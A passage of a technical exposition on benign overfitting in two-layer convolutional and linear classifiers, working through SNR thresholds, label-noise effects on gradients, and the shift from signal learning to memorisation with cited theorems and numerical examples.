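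The proof of the lower bound compares the noise patches ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v, where v is a fixed vector of length at most 0.06σ. A small multiple of the sum of one class's training noise vectors can serve as v, because the filters respond strongly in that direction. Below the threshold, adding v changes the network's response to noise by several times its response to the signal, so the noise response must exceed the signal response for at least one of the four patches. Adding such a short vector barely changes how likely a patch is, so the noise response exceeds the signal response with a probability of at least 0.22. The noise favours the wrong class half of the time, which makes the error on the true class at least 0.11. For small p, the test error is therefore at least p + 0.1.

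One of the theorem's conditions has a consequence that is easy to overlook. The dimension must satisfy d ≥ C·n‖μ‖²·log(T*)/σ², where T* is the longest training time considered. Rearranging this gives

n·SNR² ≤ 1/(C·log T*)

In every case the theorem covers, noise memorisation outweighs signal learning on each training example, even when the network generalises almost perfectly. Benign overfitting occurs here when the SNR is between about (nd)^(−1/4) and about n^(−1/2), a range that exists only if d is larger than n. With 100 examples and a million dimensions, the range is 0.01 to 0.1. Networks trained on data with a higher SNR should also generalise well, but the theorem does not cover them.

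To test the threshold, Kou and colleagues ran the 20-example simulation described earlier for many combinations of d between 100 and 1,100 and ‖μ‖ between 1 and 11, so n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) ranged from about 0.02 to 2,900. Every run reached a training loss below 0.01. Colour maps of the test error, measured on 1,000 new examples, show one region of high error and one of low error, in line with the theorem.

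The theory predicts that the critical ‖μ‖ should rise by a factor of 11^(1/4), about 1.8, between d = 100 and d = 1,100. If n·SNR² set the boundary instead, the factor would be √11, about 3.3. The paper thresholds one of its maps at an error of 0.2 to show the boundary but fits no curve to it, so the experiment is better evidence for the transition than for the exponent. Part of the grid also lies outside the theorem's conditions. For instance, with ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, n·SNR² is 5, and the signal outweighs the noise even on the training examples.

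### Squared ReLU, the case in between

Between ReLU and the cubic activation lies φ(z) = max(0, z)², with q = 2. Its slope is proportional to the response, so each step multiplies a filter's overlap with a patch by a fixed factor, and the growth is exponential. The growth rates are

signal: η‖μ‖²/(2m)  noise of one example: ησ²d/(nm)

The ratio of the signal's growth rate to the noise's is n·SNR²/2, the same quantity that gives γ/ρᵢ in a ReLU network, but here it is an exponent. If the overlap with a noise patch grows by a factor G, the overlap with the signal grows by only G^(n·SNR²/2) in the same time. Smaller initial weights require a larger G, which widens the gap.

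For this activation, *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* proves that ordinary gradient descent on correctly labelled data memorises noise when the SNR is below about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The training loss becomes as small as desired, but the test error stays at 0.24 or higher. In a simulation with n = 200, d = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 2 and σ = 0.5, gradient descent drove the training loss almost to zero, but noise memorisation far exceeded signal learning and test accuracy was poor.

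In that simulation n·SNR² was 1.6, so the signal's growth rate was 0.8 times that of the noise, and the signal's initial overlap was also smaller. The same data look easy by the ReLU criterion, since n·d·SNR⁴ is about 26. A wider set of runs, with n from 100 to 700 and SNR from 0.03 to 0.10, was consistent with a boundary near SNR = 1/√n.

### One data set under three criteria

The table compares networks with each activation on the earlier example of 100 correctly labelled images with an SNR of 0.05 (d = 1,000,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 50), using the same training settings. All entries are rough estimates that ignore logarithms and unknown constants.

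| | ReLU | Squared ReLU | Cubic ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the early phase | steady | exponential | faster than exponential |
| Criterion for good predictions on new images | n·d·SNR⁴ large | n·SNR² large | n·SNR³ large |
| Value in this example | 625 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| SNR at which the criterion equals 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.215 |
| Steps until the noise response reaches about 1 | 2,000 | 4,600 | 67,000 |
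| Signal coefficient γ at that point | 0.125 | 0.0004 | 0.000003 |
| Prediction for a new image | almost always right | close to chance | close to chance |

The random response to a new noise patch is about 0.01 when the noise response on the training examples reaches 1. A γ of 0.125 is well above that, while the values in the other two columns are too small to stand out from it. At this SNR, the squared network would need about 400 images and the cubic one about 8,000, while 100 are plenty for ReLU.

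The ReLU network also has n·SNR² = 0.25, but here the value only means that memorised noise contributes more than the signal to the output for each training image. It doesn't determine how well the network classifies new images. Suppose training continues until ρᵢ is about 8 in the filters that store image i. Then γ is about 1. The output for a cat in the training set is about 5, with 4 from its stored noise and 1 from the signal. A new cat gets 1 from the signal, with a random error of about 0.04, so the network classifies it correctly. A training cat labelled "dog" would get −4 + 1 = −3, so the network would reproduce the wrong label.

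The formal theorems have stricter conditions than these estimates, and a million dimensions are too few for the cubic theorem, as noted earlier. For ReLU, n‖μ‖²/σ² is 250,000 and n² is 10,000. Both are below d, but Kou and colleagues multiply them by logarithms and an unspecified constant, so the example may not meet the ReLU theorem's conditions either.

### Test loss and test error

The ReLU network in this example classifies new images almost perfectly, yet its test loss is not small. A margin of 1 on a new cat gives a loss of log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31, while a margin of 5 on a training cat gives about 0.007. The margin on new images stays near one fifth of the margin on training images, so the test loss falls far more slowly than the training loss as training continues.

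The difference between test loss and test error matters when comparing the published theorems. Cao and colleagues prove that a memorising cubic network has a test loss of at least 0.1. The ReLU network above also exceeds 0.1 but makes hardly any mistakes, so this bound alone doesn't establish poor accuracy. The stronger evidence in the cubic case is that γ never grows beyond roughly its initial scale, which leaves the network with almost nothing to base a correct prediction on. The results for ReLU and squared ReLU bound the test error directly.

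The logistic loss is also awkward for data with wrong labels, such as those of Kou and colleagues, because a confident, correct prediction has a high loss when a test example's given label is wrong.

### The same threshold in a linear classifier

The ReLU threshold also appears in linear classification. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) study inputs that are the sum of signal and noise, x = yμ + ξ, where a share of the labels may be wrong. They use the maximum-margin classifier, which is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this classifier's direction if training continues indefinitely. For Gaussian noise and d well above n², they prove that the test error approaches the share of wrong labels if ‖μ‖/σ is much larger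 than (d/n)^(1/4), and fails to do so otherwise. Equivalently, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) must be large.

Geometry explains how a classifier can consist mostly of noise and still work. With correct labels, and with all the noise vectors perpendicular to one another and to μ, the maximum-margin weights point in the direction μ + z, where z is the average of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Because these n vectors are perpendicular and have length σ√d, z has length σ√(d/n).

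In the running example, that length is 100, against 50 for the signal, so noise makes up 80% of the squared length of the weights. What matters for a new example is how far μ lies from the decision boundary, and that distance is

‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n) = 2,500 / √12,500 ≈ 22

Noise moves a new example across the boundary only if the noise's component along the weights exceeds 22, and that component has a standard deviation of 1.

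The formula also shows why the behaviour changes again at n·SNR² = 1, where ‖μ‖ equals σ√(d/n) and signal and noise contribute equally to the weights. The distance grows like ‖μ‖² below this point and like ‖μ‖ above it. Hashimoto and colleagues find that wrong labels affect the result only above this point, where accuracy stops improving as the signal gets stronger and settles at a level that depends on p·n/d. The classifier must also give mislabelled examples a positive margin, and their signal points the wrong way, so the weight along μ cannot grow freely relative to the memorised noise. In the running example with p = 0.1, this limit is negligible because p·n/d is 0.00001.

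They also relax the assumptions about the noise. Its entries need not be Gaussian, and the noise vectors may have quite different lengths, provided they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the signal. This suggests that the neural network theorems assume Gaussian patches for convenience, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

### Data that no linear rule can classify

A linear classifier has the same threshold, so the ReLU theorem might reveal little about what a network adds. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) replaces the signal with one that no linear rule can learn. Given two perpendicular vectors a and b, the signal patch is a + b or −(a + b) with equal probability for class +1, and a − b or −(a − b) with equal probability for class −1. The other patch is Gaussian noise as before, and a share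 p of the labels is wrong. An input x and its negative −x are equally likely and have the same label, but a linear rule gives them opposite answers, so it is right exactly half of the time.

A two-layer ReLU network learns these data under the same condition as before. When n‖μ‖⁴ is above a constant times σ⁴d, with ‖μ‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², the test error is at most p + exp(−C·n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)). When n‖μ‖⁴ is below another constant times σ⁴d, the test error exceeds p by a fixed amount. Meng and colleagues show that class +1 filters with a positive initial overlap with a + b move further towards it, while those with a negative overlap move towards −(a + b). Each filter learns from about a quarter of the examples instead of half, which changes the constant in the threshold but not its form.

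This result requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below one half. The cosine is zero when a and b are equally long, and approaches 1 when one is much longer than the other. A positive cosine means examples of class −1 partly undo what class +1 filters learn. The proof guarantees only that no example pushes more than about twice as hard as another, so in the worst case the opposing push is twice the cosine times the helpful push.

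For larger cosines, Meng and colleagues prove a weaker result by a different method, with stricter conditions on d and much larger initial weights. Benign overfitting then requires ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² to exceed about m²σ⁴d, and harmful overfitting is certain only when ‖μ‖⁴ is below about mσ⁴d. Neither condition depends on the number of examples, n, because the initial weights are so large. Their response to new noise is about nm/√d, which is larger than the response from stored noise. The response to new noise and γ both grow in proportion to n, so n cancels when the two are compared. The threshold therefore depends on the initial weights as well as on the data and the activation.

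The experiments in the paper use a cosine of 0.8, well outside the range of the first theorem, and small initial weights. The networks have m = 40, the label noise rate is 0.1, and training lasts 200 epochs. One plot shows test accuracy against n and σ⁴d/‖μ‖⁴, with d fixed at 200 and n varied from 4 to 598. The other shows it against d and n‖μ‖⁴/σ⁴, with n fixed at 80 and d varied from 10 to 406. In both, the lines of equal accuracy are straight.

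This is a better test of the exponent than Kou's colour maps, because a threshold with a different power of ‖μ‖ would give curved lines on these axes. Meng and colleagues judged straightness by eye, and some runs had more examples than dimensions, which the theorems exclude. Still, accuracy rose with n even at a cosine of 0.8, so the limit of one half on the cosine probably comes from the method of proof.

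## Why do clean and mislabelled examples push the network in opposite directions?

A correctly labelled cat image and a mislabelled one contain the same signal patch but have opposite given labels. Gradient descent raises the network's "cat" response to the signal to fit the first and lowers it to fit the second, so its updates to γ partly cancel. Memorising input noise avoids this conflict because each example has its own noise vector, and storing it barely affects any other example. Wrong labels therefore slow signal learning but not noise memorisation.

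### The two parts of one example's gradient

In the update rule given earlier, example i adds this vector to a filter w of class j at each step:

(η/nm) · sᵢ · j · [ ỹᵢyᵢ · φ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩) · μ + ỹᵢ · φ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) · ξᵢ ]

The first term, the signal part, carries the sign of ỹᵢyᵢ, which is +1 for a clean example and −1 for a mislabelled one. The second term, the noise part, depends only on the given label.

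The table shows the resulting directions for a filter of class +1 ("cat") that responds to both patches. For a filter of class −1, the directions along μ and ξ are reversed, but the effect on γ is the same.

| Image | Given label | Signal part | Noise part | Effect on γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | towards μ | towards ξ | up |
| Dog | dog | towards μ | away from ξ | up |
| Cat | dog | away from μ | away from ξ | down |
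| Dog | cat | away from μ | towards ξ | down |

The noise part always improves the fit to the given label. For the cat labelled "dog", it makes the "cat" filters respond less to that image's noise and the "dog" filters respond more. The signal part also improves the fit to the given label, but it changes the output for every other cat. Each mislabelled cat slightly lowers the margins of all the clean cats, and each clean cat lowers the margins of the mislabelled ones.

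### Margins of γ + ρ and ρ − γ

Adding up the filters' responses gives the margins, if we ignore the small initial weights. Here γ and ρ are averages over the m filters of a class, so they measure contributions to the output.

For a clean cat, the "cat" filters respond to the signal patch with γ and to the stored noise with ρ. The "dog" filters respond to neither, so the margin is about γ + ρ. For a cat labelled "dog", the "cat" filters respond to the signal with γ, but the "dog" filters respond to the noise with ρ. The output is γ − ρ, and because the given label is −1, the margin is ρ − γ. The network fits the wrong label only if ρ exceeds γ. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* contains the same comparison in its theorem on the end of training, where the mislabelled examples that the network fits are those whose average noise coefficient in the filters of the given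 class exceeds the average signal coefficient in the filters of the true class.

A mislabelled example's margin initially falls if γ grows faster than ρ, and rises if ρ grows faster. With ReLU, γ initially grows (1 − 2p)·n·SNR² times as fast as ρ, as follows from the growth rates in the previous section. If this ratio is above 1, the network first moves towards the example's true class. If it is below 1, the network starts fitting the wrong label from the first steps. The table shows both cases for 100 images with 10% wrong labels, measuring growth in multiples of ρ's growth.

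| | SNR = 0.05 | SNR = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| n·SNR² | 0.25 | 4 |
| Growth of γ | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Change in the margin of a clean example | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| Change in the margin of a mislabelled example | +0.8 | −2.2 |

So a clean and a mislabelled example always push γ in opposite directions, but this need not stop the network from fitting both.

### How much wrong labels weaken the signal

Among N cats, the (1 − p)N correctly labelled ones push γ up and the pN mislabelled ones push it down. In the early phase every slope is about one half, so all the examples push about equally hard, and the net push is about that of (1 − 2p)N clean examples. Each wrong label therefore reduces the net push by about two examples' worth, because it removes an upward push and adds a downward one.

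By this estimate, a stronger signal or more examples must raise n·SNR² by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p) to make up for wrong labels and keep γ's lead over ρ unchanged. The same factor applies to n·SNR^q in the cubic network, because wrong labels slow the growth of the signal overlap in the same proportion.

Wrong labels have a larger effect on a ReLU network's accuracy on new images, which depends on γ divided by the random response to new noise. Wrong labels multiply γ by 1 − 2p and leave the random response unchanged. The criterion n·d·SNR⁴ is the square of this ratio, so it has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)² to compensate.

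| Share of wrong labels, p | Net push on the signal, 1 − 2p | Increase in n·SNR² for the same lead over ρ | Increase in n·d·SNR⁴ for the same accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

These multiples come from a calculation based on early growth rates, not from a published theorem. For any fixed p below one half they are constants, so they do not appear in a theorem that gives only how the threshold scales with n and d. A factor of 100 in the number of examples is still large in practice.

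At high p, chance matters as well. With 100 examples and p = 0.45, the number of wrong labels is 45, give or take 5, so right labels outnumber wrong ones by 10, give or take 10. In some training sets, wrong labels would be the majority and γ would shrink from the start.

### Why the clean majority can keep γ growing

The factor 1 − 2p holds only while all slopes are equal. Suppose γ has reached 1 and ρ has reached 0.5 for every example. Clean examples then have a margin of 1.5 and a slope of 0.18, while mislabelled examples have a margin of −0.5 and a slope of 0.62, so each mislabelled example pushes 3.4 times as hard as a clean one. With 10% wrong labels, the combined push from clean examples is still larger, at 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.16 against 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.06, so γ keeps growing. With 30% wrong labels, the clean push is smaller, at 0.13 against 0.19, and γ starts to shrink.

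If no example's slope is more than C times another's, γ is certain to grow when 1 − p > C·p, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + C). With 10% of the labels wrong, γ is therefore certain to grow if the slopes differ by a factor of less than 9.

Kou and colleagues prove a bound of this kind in the setting of their ReLU theorem, where n·SNR² is small. They call the argument automatic balance.

1. The signal contributes at most 0.25 to any margin in this setting. An example's margin therefore depends almost entirely on its own stored noise, whether its label is right or wrong.
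2. An example whose noise coefficients are ahead of the others' has a larger margin and hence a smaller slope. Its coefficients then grow more slowly, and the others catch up.
3. An example that lags may have fewer filters responding to its noise, which slows it down. But at least 40% of the filters in its class respond, so this disadvantage is at most a factor of 2.5. By the time the averaged coefficients are about 3 apart, the lagging example's slope is more than three times as large, which outweighs the disadvantage.
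4. Two margins therefore never differ by more than 5, and two slopes never differ by more than a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148.

The theorem states the condition on p only as p ≤ 1/C for a sufficiently large constant C. The constants in the proof put the limit at 1/(2(1 + e⁵)), about 0.33%, or one wrong label in 300. They also require more than a million training examples to keep the probability of failure at this step to at most 1%.

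The real limit is probably much higher, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every mislabelled example has the largest possible slope and every clean one the smallest. In Kou and colleagues' 20-example simulation, described earlier, overfitting was benign with 10% wrong labels, and the largest and smallest margins stayed within 6 of each other.

When n·SNR² is larger, the signal contributes a substantial part of each margin and this proof no longer applies. Clean and mislabelled margins then separate early, and the mislabelled examples' larger slopes eventually help shift training from signal learning to memorisation.

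### Opposite gradients in networks trained on images

The reversal doesn't depend on the two-patch model. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, start from a formula that holds for any network with one output. Let h be the output before a final function squeezes it into a value f between 0 and 1, and let the labels be 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss on one example is

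(f − label) · ∇h

where ∇h is the direction in weight space that raises h for this input. The label appears only in the factor f − label. At the start of training f is about 0.5, so changing the label from 1 to 0 changes the factor from −0.5 to +0.5 and reverses the whole gradient.

For a mislabelled cat to work against clean cats, different cats must also have similar ∇h. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for similar inputs in infinitely wide two-layer networks with random starting weights. In the ReLU case, two inputs at an angle of θ have gradients at an angle whose cosine is

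((π − θ)/π) · cos θ + sin θ/(2π)

Inputs 30° apart then have gradients about 37° apart, and perpendicular inputs have gradients about 81° apart. In experiments with two-, three- and five-layer networks with 512 units per hidden layer, similar inputs also had similar gradients.

They then measured the angles directly, in an untrained two-layer ReLU network on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 with 30% of the labels flipped. For each class, they added up the gradients of all clean images and, separately, those of all mislabelled images. The angle between the two sums was close to 180°.

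Adding up many gradients matters for this result, because the parts specific to single images mostly cancel. In the two-patch model, the cosine of the angle between the sums for N₁ clean and N₂ mislabelled cats is about

−1 / √( (1 + 1/(N₁·SNR²)) · (1 + 1/(N₂·SNR²)) )

With 45 clean and 5 mislabelled cats at an SNR of 0.05, the angle between the two summed gradients is only about 92°, so they are nearly perpendicular. With 4,200 and 1,800 cats, roughly the numbers for one MNIST digit at 30% label noise, the angle is about 150° at the same SNR and 172° at an SNR of 0.2. An angle near 180° suggests that the shared feature dominates the summed gradients, but each individual gradient may still have a sizeable noise part.

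### Wrong labels as a smaller step size

At the start, the clean sum is longer than the mislabelled one by a factor of (1 − p)/p, simply because there are more clean examples. If the two sums point in exactly opposite directions, the mislabelled sum equals −r times the clean one, with r = p/(1 − p). Liu and colleagues show that gradient descent on the noisy labels then takes the same steps as gradient descent on the true labels, except that the learning rate is multiplied by

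(1 − r)/(1 + r) = 1 − 2p

The same factor appears in the two-patch model. When 40% of labels are wrong, training moves in the right direction at a fifth of the speed it would with clean labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that early training on CIFAR-10 also slowed for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, as the share of wrong labels rose.

So for small steps, the loss on clean examples falls while the loss on mislabelled ones rises. Liu and colleagues prove this for as long as the two sums stay exactly opposed and the clean sum stays longer. The proof relies mostly on that assumption, which excludes the noise part of a mislabelled example's own gradient. In the two-patch model, this amounts to setting ρ to zero.

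The experiments are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on the MNIST digits 7 and 9, using batches of 256 images and 40% wrong labels. (An appendix gives 30%, but the measured initial ratio of the two sums, about 1.5, fits 40%.) Early in training, the error on mislabelled images, measured against their given labels, rose from 50% towards 100%, while the error on clean images fell. Networks with 32 to 2,048 units per layer behaved the same way.

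The same pattern appeared in a small convolutional network trained on all ten digits, at noise rates from 10% to 40%, and in a nine-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels.

### More than two classes

Wrong labels do less harm at the start of training with ten classes than with two. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1. For a clean cat, the target on the "cat" output is 1, so the output is 0.9 too low. For a cat labelled "dog", the target is 0, so the output is only 0.1 too high. Each clean cat therefore pushes this output nine times as hard as a mislabelled one. At 40% wrong labels, the clean sum is 13.5 times as long as the mislabelled sum, compared with 1.5 times with two classes.

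For K classes, Liu and colleagues' formulas give a net push on the correct output of 1 − p·K/(K − 1), where p is the fraction of wrong labels. This is 1 − 2p when K = 2. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the push is 0.56, and it stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong, which is the rate that random labelling would give.

The multilayer perceptron results in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* fit this picture. After five passes through the data, the networks predicted the true class for 96% of mislabelled examples when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. They predicted the given wrong label for at most 3%. With only two classes, a network trained on 80% wrong labels would instead learn to swap the classes.

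### Coherent gradients

A related explanation considers how well the gradients of different examples agree, rather than tracking a particular signal. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, call gradients coherent when they point in similar directions. Gradient descent follows the average gradient, which has larger components in directions that many examples share than in directions that only one example supports. Weights therefore change most in ways that benefit many examples. Removing a single training example hardly alters these shared directions, and they argue that this is why the resulting changes carry over to new data.

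A simple illustration is a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has one private feature, and all four share another feature that predicts the label. In the average gradient, the component for the shared feature is 1 and each private component is ¼, so the shared weight grows four times as fast as each private weight.

If one of the four labels is flipped, the shared component becomes (3 − 1)/4 = ½, while each private component stays at ¼. The advantage of the shared feature drops from 4 to 2, which matches the factor 1 − 2p = ½ for p = ¼. In the first step, the output for a clean example moves towards its label by ½ + ¼ = ¾, in units of the step size. The output for the mislabelled example moves by ¼ − ½ = −¼, away from its given label. These movements correspond to the margins γ + ρ and ρ − γ in the sign analysis.

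Chatterjee and Zielinski tested the idea on a large network by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet photographs with random labels on half of the images. The gradients of correctly labelled images were more coherent, and the network learned those images much faster. When they trained a network on one image at a time, images that a network normally learns early took no fewer steps to fit than images it normally learns late. The early-learned images were faster to learn only when the training set contained many of them. This is good evidence that the speed comes from agreement between examples rather than from a property of each image.

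Coherence is slightly different from the opposition described above. In a two-class problem, the gradients of mislabelled cats align with each other about as well as those of clean cats do, but the clean cats outweigh them at first because there are more of them. With 1,000 classes, the random wrong labels of a thousand cats fall on about 630 different classes, so the gradients of these cats have little in common and mostly dilute the signal instead of cancelling it. *Fisher Rank Inflation* offers some support for the many-class picture, even with only ten classes. For much of training, the gradients of mislabelled images were spread over more directions than those of clean images.

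### Random flips and a clean majority

The sign analysis and the coherence account both rely on the wrong labels being random. If an annotator labelled every black cat "dog", many examples would share a feature, black fur, that predicts the given label. Gradient descent would learn this feature as it would a true signal, and the network would misclassify new black cats. In discussing their own results, Chatterjee and Zielinski similarly note that incorrectly labelled examples may have some coherence among themselves, and that what the network learns from them can then harm its test accuracy.

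Both explanations also require that, within each class, correct labels outnumber wrong ones or, with many classes, that the correct label is more common than any single wrong label. If 30% of cats and 10% of dogs have wrong labels, the overall rate is 20%, but the net push is 0.4 from the cats (0.7 − 0.3) and 0.8 from the dogs (0.9 − 0.1). In a ReLU network, the "cat" filters would then learn the signal at about half the speed of the "dog" filters.

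Even when labels are flipped at random and most examples are clean, opposing gradients don't determine which examples the network fits first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found that, at the start of training on arithmetic tasks, the summed gradient of the clean examples had a negative inner product with that of the mislabelled examples, yet accuracy on the mislabelled examples could rise first. The gradients conflicted only partly, and enough of each mislabelled example's own gradient remained for the network to fit its wrong label.

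## When does training under label noise turn from signal to memorisation?

Training turns towards memorisation when the signal coefficient γ has grown so large that the upward push from clean examples and the downward push from mislabelled ones nearly cancel. By then the network fits the clean examples, so their loss slopes are small. It also predicts the true class of the mislabelled examples, which contradicts their given labels, so their loss slopes are large. The growth of γ then stalls, and the training loss can fall further mainly through the noise coefficients ρᵢ.

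Training can turn from signal to memorisation only if signal learning is ahead of noise memorisation at first. For a ReLU network, the early growth rates derived above imply that this requires n·SNR² to exceed about 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.25 when 10% of the labels are wrong.

### Where the two pushes cancel

The calculation in this part and the next follows from the update rule for a ReLU network. It is a derivation, not a published theorem. To begin with, suppose that ρ is still negligible. A clean example then has a margin of γ and a mislabelled one has a margin of −γ, so their slopes are

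clean: 1/(1 + e^γ)  mislabelled: 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

The second slope is e^γ times the first. Clean examples outnumber mislabelled ones by (1 − p)/p, so the two pushes cancel when e^γ = (1 − p)/p, which gives

γ = ln((1 − p)/p)

| Share of wrong labels, p | γ at which the pushes cancel | Training loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.69 |

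Under the logistic loss, an output of 2.20 corresponds to a probability of 90% for "cat". In a training set with 10% wrong labels, 90% of the images with the cat signal are labelled "cat". A network that uses only the signal therefore reaches its lowest loss by giving all these images a 90% probability, and a larger γ would raise the loss. The loss starts at 0.69, and the signal alone can remove about half of it with 10% wrong labels but almost none with 45%.

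### The coefficients as memorisation builds up

In reality, the ρᵢ grow from the first step. Let ρ_c and ρ_m be the average noise coefficients of clean and mislabelled examples, again averaged over all filters of the class that the example is labelled as. Each step changes an example's own ρ in proportion to its slope, and the same slope sets its push on γ. Adding up all the steps since the start therefore gives

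γ = n·SNR² · [(1 − p)·ρ_c − p·ρ_m]

The margins are γ + ρ_c for clean examples and ρ_m − γ for mislabelled ones, so these equations determine the whole course of training, as long as the steps are small and examples of the same kind behave alike. The table shows the result for p = 0.1 and n·SNR² = 20, from the start of training until the network begins to predict the wrong labels.

| Time elapsed | γ | ρ_c | ρ_m | Margin, clean | Margin, mislabelled | Clean push ÷ mislabelled push |
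|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 6% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.3 | 1.5 |
| 54% | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.1 |

γ covers most of the distance to 2.20 in the first fifth of this period and then creeps upwards. Meanwhile ρ_m grows at a steady pace, because the slopes of the mislabelled examples stay above one half. Their margin reaches its lowest point early, at about −1.3, and has been rising for a long time before any prediction changes. Anyone watching only the accuracy on mislabelled examples would date the turn too late.

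In this calculation γ never falls. As memorisation raises the margins of the mislabelled examples, their slopes shrink, and near the balance point they shrink proportionally slightly faster than those of the clean examples. The clean examples therefore always push γ up slightly more than the mislabelled ones push it down. γ can fall only through something the averages leave out, such as a training step large enough to overshoot the balance.

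Memorisation starts earlier when the signal is weaker. At n·SNR² = 4, the value for 100 images with an SNR of 0.2, the mislabelled margin never drops below about −0.4, and the network begins to predict the wrong labels when γ is only 1.5. So ln((1 − p)/p) is a good estimate of where γ stalls when the signal is strong, but it is too high when the signal is weak. Multiplying n·SNR² by five delays the fitting of wrong labels by only a third.

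If training continues, the margins of clean and mislabelled examples even out and grow together, logarithmically. The equation for γ then gives

γ ≈ (1 − 2p) · n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²) · (common margin)

which is 0.76 times the common margin at n·SNR² = 20 and p = 0.1. The signal coefficient thus resumes its growth at the slow pace of everything else.

### A theorem for linear classifiers

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, when it is trained by gradient descent. (This is Sheng Liu, not the Liu of the clean-priority experiments.) Each input is the sum of a signal, +v or −v depending on the class, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The vector v has length 1, and σ is a small constant. With probability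 Δ, a label is replaced by the result of a fair coin toss, so the share of wrong labels is p = Δ/2.

The number of examples n and the dimension d both go to infinity, with d/n between 1 − p and 1. With 10% wrong labels, d is between 90% and 100% of n. In the two-patch theorems, by contrast, d exceeds n² and the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. The signal is strong by the measure used above, since n·SNR² = n/(σ²d) is larger than 1/σ².

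The theorem has three parts, and each holds with probability tending to one.

1. Early learning. Let T be the first step at which the weights' inner product with v reaches 0.1. Until then, the cosine of the angle between each update and v is at least 1/6, whereas for a random direction it would be close to zero. At the start the classifier gives about half of the mislabelled examples their true class, and at step T it does so for more than 99.99% of them.
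2. Vanishing clean gradients. Between the start and step T, the weighting factors that multiply the clean examples in the gradient shrink, while those of the mislabelled examples grow. The mean square of the factors starts near 1 in both groups, and changes by at least 0.05.
3. Memorisation. As the number of steps goes to infinity, the classifier fits every given label, right or wrong.

The third part relies more on geometry than on training. Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually fits all labels if some hyperplane separates the two labelled groups, so Liu and colleagues only need to show that one almost certainly exists. They use a classical count of how many labellings of n points in d dimensions a hyperplane can separate. In the worst case, the labellings that no hyperplane can separate would be those with the fewest wrong labels, up to about n − d. The training set has about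 pn wrong labels, so it is almost certainly not one of these when pn exceeds n − d, which happens when d/n exceeds 1 − p.

The theorem establishes how training begins and where it ends, but the turn from signal to memorisation happens between those points. At step T the signal contributes only 0.1 to the margin, so the loss slopes are about 0.475 for clean examples and 0.525 for mislabelled ones. With 10% wrong labels, the combined push from the clean examples is still about eight times that from the mislabelled ones. The two would not cancel until the signal's contribution reached about 2.20.

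Liu and colleagues trained the linear classifier on 50 points in 100 dimensions, with σ = 0.1 and 40% of the labels flipped. They also trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% random flips. In both experiments, the clean examples had the larger average weighting factor at first, and the mislabelled examples had the larger one after the early phase. Both models then memorised the wrong labels. The linear run has twice as many dimensions as examples, which makes memorisation easier than in the theorem, but it shows that the shift from signal to memorisation needs neither hidden layers nor separate patches.

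### Two stages in a ReLU network

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves a two-stage result for the ReLU network and the two-patch data. Cat and dog labels may flip at different rates, both constants below one half. The key assumption is that n·SNR² has constant order, neither vanishing nor growing without limit as n and d increase, so either signal learning or noise memorisation can lead. As in the theorem of Kou and colleagues, d must exceed n² by logarithmic factors, and the initial weights must be small.

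Stage I ends at a step T₁ of order nm/(ησ²d), the time that the noise coefficients need to reach constant size. At T₁:

- γ exceeds the noise coefficient of every training example in every filter;
- the network predicts the given label of every clean example;
- the network predicts the true class of every mislabelled example, so it gets all of their given labels wrong.

The proof bounds how fast the signal and noise coefficients grow. While all coefficients are small, every slope lies between c and 1, where c is a constant slightly below one half. In one step, a noise coefficient grows by at most 1.01·ησ²d/(nm), and the signal coefficient γ grows by at least 0.49·c·η‖μ‖²/m. The signal therefore leads if n·SNR² exceeds about 2.07/c. The predictions follow from the margins γ + ρ and ρ − γ.

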